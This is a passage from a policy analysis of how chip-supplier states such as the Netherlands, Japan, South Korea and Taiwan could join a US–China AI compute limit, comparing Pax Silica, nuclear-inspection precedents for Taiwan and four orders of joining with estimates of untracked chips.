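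In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related certificate with an additional penalty in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them. Both rules could be conditions for keeping a certificate, so a government that sold chips to an uncertified country would put its own exports at risk. This gives the club a way to punish a supplier it needs too much to expel. In principle, members could bar some of the Netherlands' other exports while still buying from ASML. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a military training run.

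Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a more openly competitive coalition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure their supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would share the benefits with a growing group of supporters until the adversaries were better off accepting the same bargain than competing. A coalition scaling up quickly can hardly impose a tight cap on itself, so any mutual limit would have to wait until its adversaries accepted the bargain. Amodei's emphasis had changed by September 2026, when he called for global cooperation and for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

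Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, is more explicit about the supplier states' role. Its sketch of an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as founding members because of their place in the chip supply chain. Founders would have a stake in the project and a say in how it was run. For a government that already has plenty of chips, those may be better reasons to join than access to hardware.

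### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, is the closest thing to a chip-supplier club today. The first seven signatories of its declaration, in December 2025, included Japan and South Korea, according to Singapore's digital ministry, which calls the declaration non-binding (MDDI, 2025). The Netherlands and the EU signed in June 2026. In November, ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration.

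| | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | Signed December 2025 | Signed November 2026 |
| **South Korea** | Signed December 2025 | Signed November 2026 |
| **Netherlands** | Signed June 2026 | Not among the ten signatories |
| **Taiwan** | Attended the June 2026 summit without signing | Not among the ten signatories |

The Netherlands may only be late in signing. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that the Netherlands would sign the following week with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. No news of their signing seems to have followed. Taiwan's position is less clear, though the headline metadata of TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) confirms that it attended the June summit as a non-signatory.

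Neither declaration requires its signatories to limit compute. In the December text, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full, the signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend" various kinds of cooperation. The passage closest to a chip control is about coordinating enforcement of the signatories' own policies to keep sensitive technologies from "countries or entities of concern".

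The November text goes a little further by defining those technologies. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers goods, software, materials and "means of production" that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft, illicit transfer or misuse could endanger the signatories. AI chips and lithography machines would presumably qualify. But the signatories did not agree on a list of items, common licence conditions, a system for telling each other about refused licences, or a penalty for signatories that undercut the others.

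Other parts of Pax Silica are at odds with a cap. At the June summit, nearly three dozen countries committed to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands (2026) justified its membership by citing the prospect of more AI financing, more high-tech jobs and a continued leading role in chips, all of which a strict compute limit would threaten.

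The initiative also does little so far to reward members with chips. A March commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Pax Silica's promise of access to American AI technology came with no licensing requirements. But the US rule on data centres abroad, issued within about a day of the San Francisco signing, requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, one of the ten signatories. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump said on 20 November he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, members such as the United Arab Emirates and Qatar could lose much of what they might hope to gain from the group.

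Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sums up the complaint as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Cytera quotes him in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis and wants Pax Silica to state who may join and what partners must do.

Pax Silica could still become a working club. The San Francisco signatories plan five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation and one on AI security and resilience. WAM, the Emirati state news agency, reports in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) that officials have discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. A shared chip register would be a sensible early project because it would help members fight smuggling, which many of them already want to stop, without requiring anyone to accept a compute limit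 first.

### A club instead of a US–China agreement

A club's main advantage over a US–China agreement is that it can start without China. Its members already have the legal power to license most of the relevant goods. They could close gaps between their rules, keep large orders of chips away from countries that refuse inspections, and have something to offer China later.

Such a club would leave the two largest AI powers free to train whatever they liked, unless its rules also capped its members' own AI compute. Shared export conditions would not affect an American company training a model at home, and China would keep making Ascend chips.

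Members could try to fix half of this by capping themselves, say at 10²⁷ FLOP. On paper, a single developer with all of Huawei's 2026 output could pass that mark in about two weeks. Even if the Ascend chips' weaker performance in training stretched this to a month or two, China would have enough hardware. Washington would therefore want the right to abandon the cap as soon as China exceeded it. The cap would then last only as long as China chose to respect it, so the members would again need an agreement with Beijing.

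Supporters of a club might reply that it is the best way to get that agreement, because China would have more reason to bargain if it were cut off from machines and memory. Amodei made roughly this argument in 2024. The approach could work for a few years, while Chinese factories still need foreign equipment. Trump has pointed to its limits, telling reporters that if the United States did not sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves".

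A club that didn't cap its own members' AI compute could make the race worse. If American companies kept scaling up while the club held back Chinese rivals, Beijing would see the club as a coalition meant to win the race. It would have strong reason to invest heavily in its own chips and to hide how many it had.

### A club alongside a US–China agreement

A club would be much more useful if Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit. On 20 November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. If those guardrails ever included a compute limit, somebody would have to stop other countries from exceeding it. The club could sell chips to any country that accepted monitoring and refuse to sell to the rest.

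American export law could do some of this at first, but one government would find it harder to bend a club's rules. If Washington wanted to exempt a friendly country from inspections, it would need the other members' consent. The supplier states would vote on rules that Washington now mostly sets for them. If the register sent its records to both Washington and Beijing, China would not have to rely on American figures for shipments from Taiwanese factories.

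China would have to apply the same conditions to its own exports. It has few AI chips to spare now, but if its production grew as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case, a third country that disliked the club's terms could order from Huawei by 2030. The club could therefore work without Chinese cooperation for a while, but probably not into the 2030s.

Pax Silica would be an awkward choice for this job. Its members have promised to protect sensitive technology from "hostile actors", and although neither declaration names China, most readers will take the phrase to mean China. Sharing factory records with Beijing would conflict with that promise. Japan and South Korea might find it easier to join a separate body while staying in Pax Silica.

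The four suppliers could also try to run a club without the United States. Beijing might trust it more, and some European governments would like to depend less on both powers. Eight European companies, including ASML, have formed a coalition with that aim, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). But all four suppliers depend heavily on the United States, so a club that refused to supply an American buyer might not survive the US response.

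ASML has also invested €1.7 billion in Mistral, a French AI developer, and holds about 11% of it. The two companies are building computing capacity in Europe to train models. If the Dutch government enforced a low compute limit, it would restrict both the investment and the machine sales of its most valuable chip company.

### China's objection to exclusive groupings

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the San Francisco Declaration the day after it was signed. She called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive groupings (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). She had similarly said in June that major countries should not own AI (Xinhua, 2026, *AI not owned by major countries*).

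China has also built an alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it had established by September to make AI technology and services easier for developing countries to obtain. Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) reported that an assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, warned representatives of 37 countries at a training workshop in Beijing against letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI resources. This message may appeal to governments that expect a supplier club to put them at the back of the queue. O'Keefe had already warned that benefit-sharing would have to compete with Chinese offers that came with fewer conditions.

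American officials said at the launch of Pax Silica that they did not mean to isolate any one country (VOA, 2026), but that is hard to believe. A senior American diplomat said at the June summit that advanced chips must stay in the hands of trusted partners (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit*, 2026), and Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim of Pax Silica as a coalition to compete with China.

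Another reply is that China uses its own supplies as leverage. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until late November. This makes the objection look less principled, but China could still refuse to sign an agreement that relied on a club it could not join.

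Open membership would answer the objection better. If the club published its conditions and sold chips to every country that met them, it would exclude governments for their conduct rather than their alliances. O'Keefe wants membership open to most states that accept the terms, though he doesn't settle whether they must be democracies. He notes that the dangers of AI will probably affect countries under any political system, and that China has shown some interest in preventing a catastrophe. China might still dislike conditions written by others, so it would have to help draft them.

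Full membership for China would worry the other members because Beijing could block changes to the control list, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and would learn which orders they had refused and perhaps why. A narrower arrangement might be easier to accept. China and the United States could help decide which processors count as AI chips, see the shipment records and approve the conditions for third countries, while the supplier states kept control over sales of chipmaking machines. Beijing would then get the information it needs to check American declarations.

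## How Taiwan could be bound by an agreement that China signs

Of the supplier states, Taiwan would be the most useful to inspectors and the hardest to include. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors there, but Beijing claims the island as part of China and will not sign a treaty alongside Taiwan's government. That government, officially the Republic of China, held China's seat at the United Nations until October 1971, and only about a dozen states recognise it today. The United States ended official relations in 1979 and now deals with Taiwan through a nominally private body, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT).

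Taiwan still takes part in several international regimes that China also belongs to. Depending on the regime, it accepts inspections under an agreement that predates Beijing's entry, is a member as a customs territory, participates as a "fishing entity", or unilaterally adopts rules that others wrote.

### Nuclear inspections after 1971

American officials first inspected Taiwan's nuclear material under a bilateral agreement of 1955, and the IAEA took over in 1964. The agency, Taipei and Washington signed a new agreement on 6 December 1971, six weeks after Taipei lost its UN seat and days before the agency's board recognised Beijing. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out the procedure:

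1. When the United States ships a reactor or fuel to Taiwan, both governments notify the agency, normally within two weeks of its arrival.
2. The agency adds the shipment to an inventory and inspects it to check that nobody uses it for military purposes. Any plutonium that a listed reactor produces comes under the same checks.
3. The United States suspends its own right to inspect whatever is on Taiwan's inventory.
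4. If the agency's board finds a breach, it tells the government responsible to correct it, and can impose penalties if that government does not.
5. If the agency can no longer inspect an item, it takes the item off the inventory and the American rights revive. The agency may then give Washington what it knows about the item.

Taipei therefore answers for its own breaches, with Washington as a backstop.

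The agency continued the inspections discreetly. Its lawyers held that agreements signed before the board's December resolution stayed valid unless the board decided otherwise. According to the Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972), the agency delayed publishing the text until after a board meeting so that nobody could debate it. In *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*, the Romanian diplomat Aninoiu (1972) reported that the agency was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while telling Beijing all the details. The inspectors went in October.

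Romania had sponsored the December resolution and thought the inspection violated it. But its embassy in Vienna advised against raising the matter at the board for the time being, because Beijing seemed uninterested in the agency. Canada, which was supplying Taiwan with a research reactor, told China's foreign ministry that the inspections needed to continue, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

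The timing of the signature mattered a great deal. Van Doren (1972), an American arms control official, warned in *Background Materials on US Policy Toward a ROC Reprocessing Plant* that the IAEA's board would approve no further agreements with Taipei. The 1971 safeguards agreement covered later versions of the US–Taiwan nuclear agreement, so it applied automatically when the two governments amended theirs in early 1972. Canada was worse off because it had no inspection rights of its own to revive if the IAEA had to leave, and it no longer recognised the government it would have had to negotiate them with.

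Van Doren also expected Beijing to demand an end to the inspections if it joined the IAEA. China joined in 1984, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but the inspections continued. When China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it declared Taipei's signature and ratification void but did not interfere with the inspections. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote, next to a disclaimer about legal status.

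The arrangement has become stricter. According to *IAEA*, a page from Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, Taiwan accepted the IAEA's more demanding inspection measures in 1998 through an exchange of letters. Taiwan also receives unannounced inspections and has kept a nuclear expert at its office in Austria since 1995.

The United States did most of the enforcement. In early 1977 an American team and an IAEA inspector found suspicious work at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, and the State Department demanded that Taiwan redirect the research. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes similar confrontations in 1976 and 1978. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate." In 1988 US officials found a hot cell (a shielded room for handling radioactive material) and made Taiwan dismantle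 it and shut down the Canadian reactor.

Washington could insist that Taiwan not build a bomb because Taiwan depended on it for protection, and it wanted to because a Taiwanese bomb would have damaged its new relationship with Beijing. Washington would not always have the same motive to enforce a compute limit. If TSMC secretly sold chips to an American developer, Beijing would be relying on the US government to punish TSMC for supplying an American company.

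### A customs territory and a fishing entity

The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits any "separate customs territory" that runs its own external trade, whether or not it is a state. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, or Chinese Taipei for short. China had insisted on joining first, and it joined three weeks before Taiwan.

WTO members review each other's trade policies and can bring complaints before a panel, but the WTO has no inspectors. Taiwan answers for its own conduct there, like any other member. Beijing accepts this in principle but prefers to treat disputes with Taiwan as internal. When Beijing objected in 2023 to Taiwan's import bans on mainland goods, its commerce ministry ran its own investigation and then withdrew tariff cuts it had granted under a cross-strait agreement.

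Fisheries bodies have gone further towards physical inspection. Taiwan has one of the world's largest tuna fleets, so a catch limit that left it out would have achieved little. The convention that created the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission lets a "fishing entity" agree in writing to be bound by its rules, and Taiwan takes part on that basis alongside China. Members may board and inspect each other's boats on the high seas, but the boarding procedures apply between a state and a fishing entity only if the state has notified the commission that it accepts them. China can therefore belong to the commission without letting Taiwanese officials board its boats.

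Taiwan has also been penalized for breaches. In 2005 the Atlantic tuna commission found that Taiwanese boats had exceeded their limits and disguised where they caught some of their fish. It cut Taiwan's bigeye tuna quota for the following year by about 70%, and Taiwan scrapped part of its fleet. The commission could enforce its rules without settling whether Taiwan was a state.

A compute agreement could use this approach by opening a protocol to any "chip-producing entity" that controls exports from its own territory. Beijing might accept the label, but it cares much less about tuna than about chips, and it would probably want to join before Taiwan and approve Taiwan's name in the agreement.

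### Adopting rules made elsewhere

Taiwan can also follow an agreement's rules without joining it. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Text of a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2014), Barack Obama told Congress that Taiwan's political status prevented it from formally acceding to multilateral non-proliferation treaties, but that it had "voluntarily assumed commitments" to follow them. The United States regards Taiwan as bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The biological convention has no inspectorate, so the only checks on Taiwan are its own officials and whatever other governments can find out. Taiwan answers for a breach under its own law and, in practice, to the United States. China has little opportunity to object because the arrangement doesn't require its signature.

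Taiwan's chip export controls work in the same way, since they follow the Wassenaar lists. Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC as restricted buyers in 2025, in a batch of 601 organisations.

Those controls do not catch every violation. In 2024, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC. TSMC suspended shipments to another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, whose order matched the silicon. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. A government that sincerely wanted to enforce a compute limit could miss a front company in the same way, so outside inspectors would still be useful.

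Taiwan's position in Pax Silica, which Focus Taiwan describes as "non-signatory participant", is also close to unilateral adoption. In a joint statement in January 2026, Taipei and Washington agreed to "endorse the principles" of the declaration, Focus Taiwan reported, but did not say whether Taiwan would sign it. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the initiative, had explained that Washington did not want to duplicate its existing economic talks with Taipei. When asked about full participation, he requested room for "sensitive conversations" between Washington and Taipei, according to Focus Taiwan. If Taiwan's status requires this much care in a group without China, an agreement that includes China will require more.

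### Three forms for chips

A neutral technical body could inspect TSMC under a three-way agreement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites. Its inspectors would count processors on the packaging lines and record their serial numbers. The IAEA allows a host to refuse particular inspectors. If the new body did the same, Taipei could keep Chinese nationals out of the factories while Beijing received the results.

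If the technical body had to leave Taiwan, the fallback in the 1971 nuclear model would restore inspection rights only to Washington, and Beijing could no longer monitor American chip purchases. To avoid this, the parties could agree in advance that a third government, perhaps Switzerland's, would take over inspections and report to both Washington and Beijing.

Alternatively, TSMC could sign a contract with the technical body and report its own output, with outside auditors checking its records. This avoids almost every question about Taiwan's status because a company is not a state. But TSMC guards its customers' secrets, and when the US Commerce Department asked chip companies about their supply chains in 2021, it replied without revealing data on individual customers. Taiwan's national security law also makes it a crime to pass certain chipmaking technologies to China, so the government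 would have to approve what the reports contained.

The United States could also obtain a commitment from Taiwan and attach it to the wider deal. Their existing nuclear agreement offers a suitable format. According to the Nuclear Safety Commission, it took effect in June 2014 and is between the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and Taiwan's unofficial office in the United States. In the text that the White House sent to Congress, each office signs "on behalf of the authorities it represents". A similar agreement on chips could commit Taiwan to sell AI processors only to monitored data centres. Washington would then promise Beijing that Taiwan would comply.

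| | Inspectors at TSMC | Reporting by TSMC | US–Taiwan undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who inspects** | Technical body | TSMC's auditors | US officials or an invited body |
| **Who answers for a breach** | Taipei, to the technical body | TSMC, under its contract | Taipei to Washington, and Washington to Beijing |
| **Likely objection in Taipei** | Foreigners would see trade secrets | Customer data could reach China | Washington could bargain the terms away |
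| **Likely objection in Beijing** | It treats Taipei as a government that can admit inspectors | No government guarantees the figures | It looks like an official pact, and the figures come through Washington |

The forms can be combined. Taiwan could make its commitment to Washington through the unofficial offices and invite the technical body to inspect, while China signed only its own agreement with the United States and received the technical body's reports. China would then get independent figures without signing a document alongside Taiwan. It has accepted a fairly similar arrangement in nuclear inspections for four decades.

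### What Taiwan could lose

Taiwan has reason to worry about negotiations over its main industry that it does not attend. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* summarises six assurances that the United States gave Taiwan in 1982, including promises not to mediate between Taiwan and China or consult Beijing before selling Taiwan arms. A compute limit would not formally break these assurances because they do not mention chips. But if American negotiators can settle with Beijing how many processors TSMC may sell and to whom, people in Taiwan may ask what else they might negotiate. Having Taiwan sign the chip terms separately, even through an unofficial office, would at least give it a chance to refuse.

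Many Taiwanese also believe in a "silicon shield", the idea that the United States would defend Taiwan partly because it needs the island's chips. The Stimson Center thinks closer cooperation on AI could strengthen the shield, but says Washington's push to move chipmaking to America has reduced Taiwanese trust. In a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI-related industries.

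A strict compute limit would weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield" by cutting demand for TSMC's most valuable products. It could also speed up the move of chip production abroad, since inspectors can visit a factory in Arizona without anyone settling Taiwan's status. Both Washington and Beijing might see relocation as the simplest solution. Taiwan could reasonably ask for a promise that the agreement would not favour chips made elsewhere.

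Taiwan's chip industry may protect it less than supporters of the "silicon shield" idea hope, since nobody knows whether chips would decide what an American president did in a war. A looser limit that relied on Taiwanese packaging lines could help Taiwan a little, because the United States and China would both need those lines to keep running under inspection.

### What Beijing would object to

Beijing has tolerated Taiwan's participation under fairly consistent conditions. Beijing did not have to sign anything that treated Taipei as an equal, Taiwan took part under a name that did not suggest statehood, and Beijing either joined first or joined after Taiwan's arrangement was already in place. A new compute body would meet the last condition only if its founders planned for it. Once China had a vote there, it could block an inspection agreement with Taiwan, much as Van Doren expected the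 IAEA's board to do after 1971.

Beijing can also withdraw its tolerance. Taiwan observed the World Health Organization's annual assembly from 2009 to 2016 by yearly invitation. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected Tsai Ing-wen, whose party still governs and rejects Beijing's claim to the island. Inspections that depended on a yearly invitation would give Beijing a way to pressure Taipei, and could lapse after an election. The nuclear agreement has no renewal date, although any party can end most of it with six months' notice.

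China might offer to declare TSMC's factories in Taiwan as its own. But it has no officials there who could check such a declaration, and Taiwan's government would refuse to cooperate. The United States could hardly accept the declaration, since it takes no position on China's claim to Taiwan.

China would need TSMC's chip counts to check American declarations, so it has a stronger reason to be flexible than it had over nuclear inspections, which mainly reassured other governments.

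### Blockade and war

Inspections tend to become patchy during a war even if inspectors stay. After the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors regained access to almost all the undamaged facilities. But five months later Iran had still not reported on the damaged ones or the material in them, according to the IAEA (2025). The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, notes that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. The IAEA also could not draw its broadest conclusion for Ukraine, that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use, although Ukraine was cooperating.

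A blockade of Taiwan would also reduce the number of chips to count. The island imports nearly all its energy and usually holds less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates about half its electricity, so chip output would fall quickly if gas shipments stopped. Chips already finished would remain. Taiwan makes about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a month at the rough 2026 rate. If a month's output left without inspection and someone could house and power it, those chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight days.

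TSMC could limit this gap by sending serial numbers every day to a register outside Taiwan. The parties could also agree that any chip leaving the island after inspectors withdraw counts as untracked until someone inspects it at its destination.

If China took Taiwan by force, it could probably make little use of the chip factories at first. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could operate them after a seizure because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Van Doren had pointed out fifty years earlier that even the American fallback inspections would end if Beijing took control. A compute limit would probably not survive such a war either.

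It would be harder to plan for a "quarantine", in which China's coast guard stopped ships travelling to or from Taiwan and called this customs enforcement. Beijing could use the compute limit to justify searching cargo for undeclared chips. Taiwan would therefore have good reason to insist that the agreement restrict inspections to factories and data centres, and forbid all parties from stopping ships or aircraft to enforce it.

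## Who should join when: four orders compared

The supplier states could come into a US–China compute limit in four main ways:

1. Two powers first: the United States and China sign and start the cap, and the suppliers join later.
2. Founding suppliers: all six governments negotiate together and start on the same day, with Taiwan taking part in some unofficial form.
3. Club first: the United States and the suppliers agree on common sales conditions, then offer China a cap.
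4. Parallel undertakings: only the United States and China sign, but each supplier separately promises to share production records and apply agreed export conditions from the first day.

### The MIRI draft's stages and its council

An appendix to the MIRI draft describes a path that begins with the United States and China and widens later. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It has six stages:

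1. The two heads of state issue a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both governments start tracking chips.
2. Senior officials get a secure channel. The two governments exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, including where the data centres are, and warn each other of large training runs.
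3. They negotiate the cap and the monitoring of chip production, and test inspection methods on each other.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it, if they have solved the problems.

Washington and Beijing have already taken a few steps that resemble the early stages. The AI safety channel that CBS News reported in September is a modest version of the secure channel. According to AsiaOne, Bessent described an understanding on military AI, which would fit in the joint declaration if both governments published it.

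The appendix mentions other countries from the start, but only in supporting roles such as voluntary disclosures. It gives no dates and does not specify when TSMC or ASML would come under the agreement. Production monitoring takes effect in stage four, so the suppliers would have to be ready by then. In a separate post on countries outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players alongside the United States and China. So MIRI's researchers do not seem to want a cap that starts without the suppliers, even though their path begins with two governments.

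But their draft would give the suppliers little say. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs the agreement. It acts only when all its members agree, and each member can veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. The council can invite other governments to debate and see sensitive information, but not to vote. Scher and colleagues want few voting members so that the rules can change quickly. They expect the council to grow, perhaps to include states with "specific leverage over AI development", which the suppliers have.

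A supplier that joined while the United States and China were the council's only members would be taking a considerable risk. Amendments bind every party once the council agrees, and parties outside the council can only make recommendations. The council may also limit the world's annual production of AI chips. The United States and China could therefore decide how many AI chips TSMC made without consulting Taiwan.

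*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-member council instead. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and other parties compete for the remaining ten. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could stand for election, but Taiwan probably could not. Most decisions need only a majority, so the other members could outvote the United States and China on rules for American and Chinese data centres, which neither country seems likely to accept.

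### One timeline for all four

To compare the four orders on a single timeline, suppose governments start work in January 2027 (month 0) and output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Factories would then make 50 million in 2027 and 125 million in 2028, or 175 million over 24 months.

The delays are guesses, though past cases offer some guidance:

- The United States and China need six months to agree on a cap, which is optimistic.
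- Suppliers that join afterwards need ten more months, about as long as Japan and the Netherlands took to follow the American controls of October 2022.
- Talks among all six governments take twice as long as talks between two.
- A club opens a shared chip register after six months, in line with the timetable that officials have discussed for Pax Silica's working groups. China takes another year to accept its offer.
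- Parallel undertakings are ready on time because the suppliers negotiate them during the US–China talks.

| Month | Two powers first | Founding suppliers | Club first | Parallel undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | US–China talks open | Six-way talks open | Club talks open | US–China talks open, with separate supplier talks |
| **6** | Cap starts without supplier records | Talks continue | Club register opens; China sees nothing | Cap starts with supplier records |
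| **12** | Suppliers still negotiating | Cap starts with supplier records | China considers the offer | Cap continues |
| **16** | Supplier records start | Cap continues | China considers the offer | Cap continues |
| **18** | Cap continues | Cap continues | China signs and receives club records | Cap continues |
| **Months of untracked output** | 16 | 12 | 18, of which 12 are in the club's register | 6 |
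| **Untracked output by month 24, in H100-equivalents** | 80 million | 50 million | 98 million, of which 79 million are in the club's register | 19 million |

"Untracked" here means every chip that left a factory before both powers were receiving supplier records, although most of those chips would end up in declared data centres. If 0.1% of untracked chips went missing, that would be 80,000 H100-equivalents under the two-powers-first order and 19,000 under parallel undertakings. At MIRI's optimistic speed, the 80,000 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months and the 19,000 in about 20 months.

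None of the four timelines would be good enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. Factories would make about 84,000 H100-equivalents a day at the start of 2027, and 0.1% of one day's output could almost complete a forbidden run in four months. A cap that strict would require records that start before it takes effect and a thorough search for older chips.

The ranking depends on the delays, not on how fast production grows. The founding-suppliers order does better than the two-powers-first order as long as bringing the suppliers into the talks adds less than ten months. That is far from certain, since the seven original nuclear suppliers took about a year and a half after India's 1974 test to agree on guidelines. Parallel undertakings would lose half their advantage over the founding-suppliers order if the records started about three months late, and all of it if the suppliers needed a year to pass disclosure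 laws.

The club does worst mainly because we assume China takes a year to respond. If the club's pressure persuaded China to sign by month 9, only 33 million H100-equivalents would be untracked, fewer than with founding suppliers. But China has reasons to wait. Trump recently suggested that the United States could allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If Beijing expects to get those chips anyway, withholding them gives it less reason to sign. Chinese factories would also stay closed to inspectors during the extra year, when they would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at this year's rate.

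### How the orders differ on the other tests

| | Two powers first | Founding suppliers | Club first | Parallel undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can block or delay** | The United States or China; later, each supplier can delay its own entry | Any of the six | Any supplier without a substitute, then China | The United States or China; a supplier can delay its own records |
| **What China must accept** | American figures on Taiwanese chips for ten months | Four US partners in the talks, including Taiwan in some form | Terms that others wrote | Promises from governments that have not joined |
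| **What suppliers gain** | Continued access to chips, on terms already fixed | A vote, and compensation agreed before the cap starts | The most influence over the terms | Narrow duties and freedom from the council's other rules |
| **If one leaves** | The powers lose its records and may have no replacement | The whole agreement may need renegotiating | Its exports could undercut the other members | The cap continues with a gap in the records |

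China would probably find the founding-supplier order harder than the table suggests. Besides dealing with the question of Taiwan's status, it would have to negotiate with the United States and four governments that depend on American protection or technology. A unanimity rule would protect China from being outvoted, but it would also let any one supplier block a change.

Parallel undertakings would require less of China, but China would need some assurance that they would last. Each supplier could send the inspection body an identical letter, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when they sent their guidelines to the IAEA in 1978. Taiwan's promise could go through Washington. Nobody would have to sign a document alongside Taipei, and China could make its own obligations conditional on receiving the records.

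Japan and the Netherlands also acted in parallel with the United States in 2023, but their rules differed enough that Chinese factories could keep buying a great deal of equipment. Sharing records is easier to coordinate than refusing sales, because a company that shares records does not directly lose customers. The export conditions would still need a common text.

### The case for letting two powers move first

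If the danger is growing quickly, an imperfect cap this year may do more good than a complete one in two years. Better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips that a forbidden run needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that they will probably eventually allow superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. By then, a perfect register of data-centre chips would be of little use. A cap is most effective early, so delaying it for a year to negotiate with Seoul and The Hague would make it less effective.

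Politics may also favour speed. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. Trump and Xi get on well, but Trump's term ends in January 2029, at month 24 of the timeline. In the club-first order, China would sign only six months before then. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two governments may want to start with relatively easy subjects, which could build trust. He was talking about farm trade, but the same reasoning would favour a two-party cap over a six-party one.

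Supporters can add that other countries are behind the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if those two stopped without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. That would leave time to bring in the suppliers.

A government can demand more for its signature once the others cannot do without it. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, pulled out in 2001. Russia had about 17%, so without it the remaining countries could reach only 47%. The European Union had already ratified the protocol and badly wanted it to take effect. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified Kyoto six months later.

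A supplier joining a compute limit late would have a similar advantage. Washington and Beijing would already have stopped large training runs and opened data centres to inspectors, and they would not want to waste that effort. Each supplier has an obvious request:

- The Netherlands could ask for an exemption from the MATCH Act.
- Japan could ask China to lift its ban on dual-use exports.
- South Korea could ask for permanent American licences for its companies' factories in China.
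- Taiwan could ask for a promise that the agreement would not favour chips made elsewhere.

Only Beijing could grant Japan's request, and the Dutch one might need a vote in Congress.

Making the suppliers founding members would not solve this problem, because any of them could then prevent the cap from taking effect. A threat to walk away would be believable, because TSMC and SK hynix would sell more chips with no cap than with a strict one, so their governments might not mind if the talks failed.

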